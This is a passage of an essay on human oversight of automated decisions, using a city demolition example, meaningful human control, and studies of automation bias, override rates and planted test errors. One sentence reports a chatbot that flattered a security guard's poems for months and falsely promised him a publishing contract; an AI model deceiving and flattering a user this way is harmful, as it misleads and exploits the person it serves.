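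Refusing or delaying an action can also be irreversible. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a cancer treatment, and a reviewer asks for another month to decide. If the tumour spreads in that time, the patient may lose the chance of a cure, as they would have after a refusal. A rule that a person must approve every irreversible act protects people the act would harm, because nothing happens until someone approves it. It doesn't protect this patient, who is harmed by the delay.

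The decision should take into account the losses from waiting as well as those from acting. In the demolition case, searching first is worth 42.5 more than acting now. If the delay carried more than about a 0.4% chance that the building would collapse and kill a passer-by, and the city also put that loss at 10,000, it should demolish immediately. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions but also can't reverse some of the warming that occurs while they wait. Sunstein also warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. Here those people might be the neighbours, who have to live beside a dangerous building while the city decides.

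### Opting and drifting

These calculations assume that someone notices a choice is irreversible before making it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about people who do notice and people who don't. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, she calls it "opting" when a person makes a big decision about their own life knowing that it is likely to change their beliefs and desires and that it cannot be undone. Afterwards, the rejected option stays with them as a measure of how their life has gone. One of her tentative examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

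She mainly asks whether anyone can opt rationally. Under decision theory, people should choose what best satisfies their desires, given their beliefs. But opting changes a person's beliefs and desires in ways they can't predict. She leaves open whether people can at least opt reasonably, and suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps where possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there.

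Small steps can also lead people into big decisions, a process Ullmann-Margalit calls "drifting". A drifting person knows they are making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. They can see only in retrospect that a series of minor choices committed them to a career or a marriage.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A system ranks some paths or recommends one, and the person accepts, applies or doesn't appeal. This looks like a choice, even though the person may never have seen the alternatives or had time to question the recommendation. Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reducing the simpler programming work that new graduates used to do. In a more extreme case, a chatbot praised a Guangdong security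 guard's poems for months, promised him a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to meet an agent who never came.

The guard's story is mainly about deception, and the student might have misjudged the job market even without AI. Ji's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often people drift this way. Its practical advice is easier to apply. Ji recommends keeping durable records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and making sure people can see the alternatives before they commit to anything irreversible. An official who sees only a score and an "approve" button could choose better if the screen also listed options to send an inspector or leave the building standing for another year.

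It is less clear that an institution can drift. Ullmann-Margalit expressly excludes decisions people make in an official role that mainly affect others, such as a judge imposing a death sentence. A note in a later version of her essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), mentions an institutional perspective, but it concerns how institutions might influence individuals' big decisions. Demolishing one house also doesn't transform a city the way emigrating transforms a person. Clearing a whole neighbourhood comes closer, because the residents who objected may have moved away by the time the council next asks people what they want.

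Still, the part of her account about awareness applies quite well here. Suppose the council buys its vacancy model to help inspectors plan their visits. A year later the inspectors have a backlog, so a manager lets buildings with a score above 0.99 skip inspection. Then the software team sends the list of approved buildings straight to the contractor, to save retyping it. Each change is small and could be reversed the next day, but together they allow the city to demolish houses that nobody has looked inside, even though nobody ever proposed that.

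This is drifting in every respect that matters for the family, but it has a different cause. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that some people who drift are deceiving themselves. In the city, everyone may have understood their own step, but nobody saw all the steps. A council can avoid drifting even if no official examines a particular house. If councillors had debated ending inspections, with an estimate of how many occupied homes the city would destroy as a result, they would have knowingly made a big decision.

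Drifting is harder to stop once a project is under way. Sunstein cites an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about American officials who start projects before studying the environmental effects. Officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun, so a late study may change nothing. Similarly, a search on the morning of the demolition, with the crew already waiting, may be worth less than the calculated 92, because that figure assumes the city will call off the demolition whenever the search finds someone.

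Reversible steps can help here too, provided someone takes them with the irreversible one in mind. Before sending a demolition crew, the city can put a notice on the door, wait, and then fit a new lock with a phone number beside it. It can reverse each of these steps within a day, and any of them might prompt an occupant to get in touch before the demolition.

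## What it takes to make a judgment

A notice on the door protects a family only if somebody pays attention to the reply. If an occupant phones and the official approves the demolition without reading the message, the city has added a step but no judgment. Telling the two apart takes a definition that someone could check against a real case. A person makes a judgment about an act if they:

1. know what the act will do and what a mistake would cost;
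2. have time to consider the case;
3. can refuse, and the refusal has an effect;
4. would have decided otherwise if the case had called for it.

Other writers have made similar lists for slightly different purposes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to reduce the risks of a system they oversee, a person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, would require a commander to know the target area, notice changes, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to call it off quickly.

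### Why each condition is needed

An official may read every page of a file and still make no judgment about demolishing the building if they believe that "approve" sends it to the inspectors. They also need to know how serious a mistake would be because, as Rudner argued, nobody can otherwise say whether the evidence is strong enough. However, Sterz and colleagues allow that an overseer may be ignorant of parts of the situation, provided they know enough to do their job.

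Time matters because quick thinking tends to ignore whatever is missing. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile target, but a brief look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An official with 300 buildings to approve in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a score and glance at a photograph, but probably not to wonder why the file has no photograph of the back of the building. Kozlovski (2025) similarly warns in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that adding a person to a system guarantees little if its pace and scale far exceed human capabilities.

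A reviewer's refusal has to change what happens. Otherwise, the action doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. The lack of a real choice may also affect how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

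A reviewer can have the knowledge, the time and the power to refuse, and use none of them. The last condition excludes this reviewer because it depends on what they would have done with a different file, for example one with a photograph of washing on the line that suggested someone lived there. "If the case had called for it" has to refer to evidence that the reviewer had or could reasonably have obtained. Otherwise, an official who sent an inspector and waited a week would not count as having made a judgment if a family moved in the night before the crew came.

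A person can make a careful, correct judgment without having knowledge. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a viewer who sees Federer serve for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon and switches off, sure that he has won. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match too, so the viewer's belief is well supported but true only by luck. An official might likewise study an inspector's photographs carefully and conclude that a building is empty, without realizing that they show the house next door. Even if the building is empty, the official has only judged that it is and doesn't know it.

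### Five reviewers

Five imaginary officials show what the definition includes and leaves out.

| The official | Knows the act and its risks | Has time | Can refuse with effect | Would have decided otherwise | Makes a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the case and agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs unread and is right | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Relies on an instrument after checking its record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if alert to its failures | Depends |
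| Refuses a random 4% of cases | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Judges well but is ignored | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but the crew goes anyway | About the building, not over the act |

Suppose two officials approve destroying the same building, one after studying the case and the other without reading it. They differ only in what they would have done if the building had shown signs of life. The first would have refused, and the second would still have signed.

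It is harder to say whether relying on an instrument counts as making a judgment. Suppose the official uses a thermal camera that detected nearly everyone in past tests. Checking that record is a judgment about the camera. To make a judgment about the building, the official must also know when the camera fails, such as when the sun has warmed the walls, and check for those conditions there. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) similarly says that researchers should establish that a scientific tool meets the standards of their discipline and understand its behaviour in those terms.

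A system's good record may not be enough to justify relying on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it was detecting snow in the background. But nobody can check everything personally. The same paper discusses a pilot, who should inspect an aircraft's systems before relying on them but also depends on engineers and mechanics to have done their work.

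An override rate of 4% doesn't show that an official is thinking independently, because refusing at random can produce the same rate. Suppose 1,000 buildings are put forward for demolition and five are occupied. An official who refuses 40 at random saves 0.2 occupied homes on average and holds up nearly 40 demolitions that should have gone ahead. A colleague who also refuses 40, but picks the ones with signs of life, might save all five. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, and the official who refuses at random is likewise still accountable.

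The official whose refusals the city ignores is the most difficult case because, in everyday speech, this person has certainly judged, like an adviser whose advice nobody takes. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility depends on how a person actually came to act, not on whether they could have brought about something else. On that theory, an official who approves a demolition for good reasons, unaware that a refusal would have changed nothing, could well be responsible for the approval. This counts against requiring that a refusal be effective. The requirement is still justified because a careful opinion that can't stop the crew doesn't protect a family asleep upstairs. It seems best to say that the official judged the building, but that the demolition didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

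### Presence, signatures and control

Organisations that want to show that a person made the decision can usually show only something weaker. A duty roster shows that someone was present, and a signature shows that someone approved, whether or not they read the file. A working "refuse" button shows that the person had the power to override the system, which is one of the four conditions.

A person can control a system without exercising judgment over what it does. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends. That operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The paper adds that automation can improve judgment by taking over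 basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation.

The United States had a stake in this distinction because it was resisting proposals to base international rules on "human control". It was still objecting in 2025, when it opposed combining "judgment" and "control" in a single standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The US example of the reflexive operator is still sound. Sharkey, who wants much stricter rules, also rejects systems in which a program selects a target and a person merely approves it, because of automation bias.

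Its examples of automation that helps are less clear-cut. One is a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The system does what the pilot wants, but the pilot makes no judgment about the manoeuvre. If anyone made that judgment, it was the people who decided beforehand when the system should take over.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to say what makes human control "meaningful", a word campaigners and governments had used without an agreed definition. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility into two conditions that a system must meet.

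One of their conditions, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. The wolf classifier fails this condition because it responds to snow rather than to the animal. A vacancy model would fail in the same way if it gave occupied houses low scores only when their front gardens were tidy.

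The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing is not satisfied in this case because no one person has all the required understanding, even though the group does.

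Tracking resembles the condition that a reviewer would have decided otherwise, but it applies to the whole system of software, staff and procedures, and the reasons can also belong to a designer or a legislator. A demolition system could respond well to the council's reasons, under a housing director who understands it and accepts responsibility, while the official at the screen signs everything unread. The system would be under meaningful human control, although nobody had judged any particular building. Such control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions for it hold when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war.

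It also matters which reasons a system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, every demolition might satisfy the immediate reasons, with a high score and no registered tenant, while the programme as a whole removes the only dry places where homeless people can sleep. An official who sees one file at a time could judge each one carefully without noticing this overall effect.

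### Necessary steps and outside corrections

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and call the role constitutive, because the process needs it. They compare a person on the loop to a switch and call the role corrective. An official in the loop can refuse by doing nothing, whereas an official on the loop has to notice the problem and act before the crew leaves. If the veto period is short, the official on the loop may have neither the time to consider a case nor any real chance to refuse.

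Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene, and who can substantially reduce its risks. They treat oversight as a corrective role. Even a careful official who approves individual decisions is badly placed to fill it, because they would be checking a process they are part of. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both jobs, and suggest that someone independent should then review the overall pattern of decisions.

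Baum and Laux also ask whether a person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist who combines a program's flags with the image and the patient's history probably could. But an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for years may have come to assess risk by the same patterns as its model, even when overriding it. They think this erodes the independence that oversight needs. Reading the file may not help an official who learned what an empty house looks like from thousands of a model's scores, because that official is likely to miss the same families that the model misses.

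### Reckoning and judgment

The four conditions require fairly little of a reviewer's character, but the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith asks for much more. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Reckoning manipulates representations without any commitment to whether they match the world, whereas judgment requires that commitment and a sense that something is at stake.

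A vacancy score turns meter readings and photographs into a number, and the calculation would run the same way if the addresses were fictional. An official who makes a judgment in Smith's sense, by contrast, thinks about the house and whoever may be asleep in it, and sends someone to look if the records seem odd. Smith claimed that nothing in AI, as researchers conceived it when he wrote, came close to judgment. He also expected reckoning systems to change the world, so impressive performance alone doesn't refute him.

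In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that this ideal is too high to guide decisions about when and how to use AI. People often fall short of it too. An official who approves a whole queue unread is capable of ethical commitment, but that capacity doesn't help the family upstairs if the official doesn't use it. To choose between the official and the software, the city would need to know how often officials exercise good judgment, and whether their failures do more harm than the software's. A utilitarian might not even consider reckoning inferior, because on that view people find the right act by calculating.

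This is a good objection to using Smith's ideal as a rule for deployment. It is weaker against the four conditions, because an ordinary official can meet them if they have a full file and half an hour, and if the contractor respects a refusal. But an official who meets them may still decide worse than the software would.

Pamuk also points out that calculation was displacing judgment long before AI. A clerk in 1960 could have stamped demolition orders from a typed list of unpaid tax bills without judging each case. Removing the software won't restore judgment if the cause is the length of the queue or the design of the form.

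That leaves the question of which tasks need judgment. Pamuk finds a possible answer in the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's political conception of judgment, on which political decisions require judgment and purely technical ones require only reckoning. How much a wrongly destroyed home should count against a cleared site is clearly a political question. Defining "empty" as six months without electricity also affects whose homes are at risk, even though it looks technical.

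### Judging by someone else's standards

An official can meet all four conditions while applying a definition of "empty" that came with the software. In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint on responsibility for AI-shaped decisions, Walton (2026) argues that something may be missing when a person controls a decision without having judged the standard behind it. Walton's main example is a recruiter whose system ranks applicants by how likely they are to be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name the person who approved each decision, but nobody ever considered whether "high performer", as the system defines it, is what the firm should want in this job.

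A defender of meaningful human control could answer that tracking already covers this, because a system with a biased idea of merit fails to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. Walton grants that reading but replies that tracking compares a system's behaviour with a set of reasons, whether or not anyone chose them. For example, a support desk might sort customers' messages by how likely each problem is to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The system tracks good reasons and its operators understand it, yet the person at the desk may never have decided how reliable a prediction must be before they act on it.

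The example separates control from judging the standards. It also suggests that the missing judgment sometimes matters very little, because a mistake at the support desk may only delay a reply. Walton considers the related objection that much of institutional life would have failed this test before AI. He answers that the failure is old, but that fluent and usually reliable systems make it easier to commit and harder to see.

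Nobody can work out every standard from scratch, so it matters whether accepting someone else's standard can itself be a judgment. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) holds that a decision is a person's own to the extent that it reflects value judgments they have understood and endorsed. A recruiter who happens to value the same qualities that the software rewards, without knowing what it rewards, hasn't endorsed the value judgments built into it. Zeiser accepts that people can't entirely avoid relying on others' values, for example when they use scientific studies, and treats ownership as a matter of degree.

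Walton thinks being able to endorse a standard isn't enough for judgment, because a person can be ready to defend a choice that nobody made. Someone has to have faced the choice, though it needn't be the person using the system. A physician who lets software draft her clinical notes works to standards that her profession set and she adopted by joining it, and she checks each note against what happened during the visit. The recruiter's firm, by contrast, bought a tool that happened to contain a standard.

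The two positions are closer than this suggests, since Zeiser sometimes requires actual endorsement and sometimes only the ability to endorse. The contrast between adopting a standard and buying one isn't very sharp either. A new doctor may have absorbed the profession's standards without questioning them, and a hiring committee may study a vendor's definition closely before paying for it. The important difference in Walton's examples seems to be whether anyone asked if the standard suited the use at hand. A vendor could think carefully about its definition of "high performer" without settling whether it fits a particular firm's vacancy.

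If so, accepting a standard can be a judgment, and the same four conditions can test whether it is. Suppose the housing director reads that the software counts a building as empty after six months without electricity. She knows the city will demolish homes on this basis, takes a week to find out how many households have lost their supply, and has the authority to change the definition. If she accepts the definition because she finds almost none, and would have rejected it had she found hundreds, she has made a judgment about a standard that someone else wrote. She has not made a judgment if she would have signed whatever the vendor sent.

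The official's judgment is needed as well as hers, because a definition that suits the city can still be wrong about one house. The official may open a file and see candles in a window and a bicycle in the hall, signs that someone might live there. But if the rules allow a refusal only when the records contain an error, the official cannot effectively refuse, because the records correctly show that nobody there has used electricity for six months.

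## Evidence on whether reviewers judge

A council that wants to know whether its officials judge each case can check some of the conditions for judgment directly, such as whether a refusal stops the crew. It can't directly observe what an official would have decided if the file had been different, so it has to infer this from how long officials spend on a case, how often they override the system, and what they do when somebody else knows that an output is wrong. Responses to known errors come closest to showing this, but they are also the hardest evidence to collect.

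### Time spent on a case

A very short review is good evidence that nobody made a judgment. The American health insurer Cigna has doctors sign off on some refusals to pay. According to internal records that the news organisation ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test being claimed, and sent mismatches to the doctors for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one described denying 50 claims in ten seconds.

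Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It describes a simple code-matching process, without AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already had. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

Most of these points concern whether the denials were correct and how much harm they did. They don't explain how a doctor could weigh a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. The average allows for only a few careful reviews, since spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred would account for all of it.

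A low rate of complaints wouldn't show that Cigna's denials were right. The company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had it.

Longer reviews are weaker evidence of judgment, because an official can leave a file open without reading it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so the difference in checking time may be smaller.

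Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who dealt with the defect spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading. An employer who judges attention by keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

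### What override rates hide

Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and F the share of right outputs that they override. If there are only two possible answers and an override always switches to the other one, the final error rate is

e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

The first term is the errors that the reviewer lets through, and the second is the errors that the reviewer introduces.

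Suppose the model labels 1,000 buildings "empty" and 50 of them are occupied. An official refuses to demolish 20 of the occupied buildings (40%) and 19 of the empty ones (2%). The official has then overridden 3.9% of the outputs, but the error rate has fallen only from 5% to 4.9%, because 30 occupied buildings are still approved for demolition and 19 empty ones are wrongly spared. A colleague who refuses 39 buildings at random has the same override rate but will stop about two wrongful demolitions and 37 justified ones, for an error rate of about 8.5%.

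| Reviewer | Model's error | H | F | Override rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mostly occupied buildings | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Refuses at random | 5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Approves everything unread | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Refuses mostly occupied buildings | 1% | 40% | 2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Approves everything unread | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first official is 20 times as likely to refuse an occupied building as an empty one, yet barely changes the error rate. The reason is that empty buildings are so much more common. Review reduces the error rate only if

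H / F > (1 − e) / e

which is 19 when the model is wrong 5% of the time and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. With the better model, an equally discerning official would raise the error rate from 1% to 2.6%, while a rubber stamp would leave it at 1%. A manager who ranked officials by their final accuracy would therefore put the rubber stamp first.

Like accuracy, the error rate doesn't measure how bad each error is. With the council's earlier figures of 100 and 10,000, the first official's correct refusals avoid losses of 200,000, and the mistaken refusals cost 1,900.

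The council can learn more from comparing H with F than from the override rate or the final error. If they are equal, the reviewer's decisions don't depend on whether the output is right. If H is much higher, something about the cases is affecting the decisions. It may not be judgment, since an official who refused every building with a car outside would probably also have a higher H than F. A low H doesn't prove carelessness either, because the files may have contained no sign that anyone lived in the buildings.

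Measuring H requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and ordinary records often don't show this. If the city never follows up on the buildings it spares, it won't learn which refusals were mistaken. The number of known errors is also small, which makes estimates imprecise. If a reviewer catches four of ten known errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for their long-run catch rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

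A reviewer who missed an error may have trusted the system too much, or might have got the case wrong even without it, and even a good estimate of H doesn't show which. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a way to distinguish the two. Researchers record a person's own answer, show them the system's, and count how often the person gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

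### An AI that gets worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

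These figures also show that the physicians overrode the AI too often when it was usually right and not often enough when it was always wrong. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last block, every answer from the AI was wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting it. The physicians must have rejected at least 58% of its answers, which is not rubber-stamping, although tossing a coin would achieve 50% on a yes-or-no question.

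The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed more abruptly than most real systems do. This may make the result more worrying, because an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one. But no patient's health depended on the answers, and physicians might listen more carefully when a patient's health is at stake.

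### A fault in a child-welfare system

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence from real decisions. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 by risk to the children. Staff see the score and decide whether to send the case for investigation. The fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, for example by counting past events as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

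Staff paid attention to the tool, since their decisions followed the scores more closely after it arrived, but they didn't follow it blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% otherwise. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the rest. Staff picked out families with greater needs even though the screen showed the same range of scores for both groups.

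Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. For the highest-risk calls, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it and close the case without an investigation. They overrode 34% of all these labels and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault. Below the top scores, staff investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

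A miscalculated score isn't quite the same as a wrong output, because most of the errors were small and the correct score was only an estimate. The study also used routine past records, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the working conditions to find out what helped. They suggest it helped that staff could still consult the county's records, where the information was correct, and had time to do so. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score might not do as well.

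The kind of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover. They have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, in predictions about what people will do. Interpreting heart sounds is a diagnostic task, while assessing a child's future risk is a prediction.

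The two studies are easier to reconcile if correcting a case and noticing a faulty system are different abilities. The county's staff could have responded to what a caller told them without suspecting a fault in the software, and many of the physicians rejected wrong answers without reporting that the AI had deteriorated. Each reviewer sees too few cases to recognise a pattern, but the organisation sees all of them, and a sudden rise in overrides could alert it to a fault that no reviewer has noticed. According to Neely, the heart-sound trial's researchers also favour monitoring at that level.

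### How much reliance varies

How often people follow wrong outputs varies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

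*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias, in the form of following incorrect AI advice, in 3.9% of cadets at the United States Military Academy and 9.0% of the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Training in the use of AI doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the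 other half, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

But the other group had correct recommendations for every case, so some of the difference may come from lacking good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. The trial had no group without AI that could separate these two effects. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

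In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%, close to the H of 40% in the worked example. Beginners resolved about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference. In some other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed a check. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one of these failures, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

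Errors were common in most of these experiments, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this effect in baggage screening, where people detect a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contain one than when half do. The same effect would make H fall as a model improves. The worked example kept H at 40% when the model's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, which was probably too high for the official at the lower error rate.

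### Answering before seeing the output

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts quick acceptance. For example, an official might have to write down whether a building looks empty before the score appears, so that the score can't influence that first answer.

Results for cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work in which it reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the output did. But the paper also cites a 373-participant experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. They did no better overall, and in the last block,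 where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the gap could be partly due to chance, but it doesn't support making reviewers answer first.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the forcing methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An official with a long queue could respond by typing "empty" every time.

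Having officials answer before they see the score may be more useful for detecting judgment than for improving it. The council can compare each official's first answer with their final one and count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. It can also easily spot someone who types "empty" for every building, provided that some of the buildings are clearly not empty.

Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points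 higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a promising way to get better diagnoses, but the scores don't show that the physicians exercised more judgment. Some may have examined the cases with a warning more closely. Others may have just followed the traffic light, and would have been misled if all three models had made the same mistake.

### Planting errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. The council could add a file for a house it knows is occupied, with enough evidence to show this, and see whether the official refuses to approve the demolition. It would have to ensure that an approval of this file never reached the demolition crew.

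Airports have long tested screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners then learn whether they spotted the fake items. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

Planted items may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when they also received 50 displays with known targets and feedback, either mixed in or in a separate block where half the displays contained a target. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how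 often the planted targets matched the real ones. Officials given planted files with washing on the line might therefore learn to look for washing without getting better at noticing a bicycle in the hall.

The gain in detection can also come with more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform sorted images of white blood cells. Participants received feedback on some of the images, and the researchers set the share of cancerous cells among these at either 20% or 50%. Among the images without feedback, the share was always 20%. When the share in the feedback images was 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms.

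This trade could look like a failure under the error formula. Suppose planted files raise an official's H from 40% to 60% and F from 2% to 4%, while the model's error rate is 5%. The final error rate rises from 4.9% to 5.8%. But in the batch of 1,000 buildings, the official saves ten more homes and wrongly spares 19 more ruins. The council should welcome that result if it values a home at around 10,000.

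Reviewers may learn to recognise test cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners identify some inserted images as artificial, and that some of these images show weapons where a terrorist would be unlikely to put them. Similarly, a planted demolition file with obviously staged photographs would measure whether officials can spot a staged file.

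The council can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI tools for lawyers, distinguishes errors that appear in a document from omissions. A reviewer can check whether a citation is invented by looking it up, but would have to repeat the research to discover that the tool missed an important precedent. So a reviewer could do very well at catching planted false citations and still have almost no chance of noticing a missing case.

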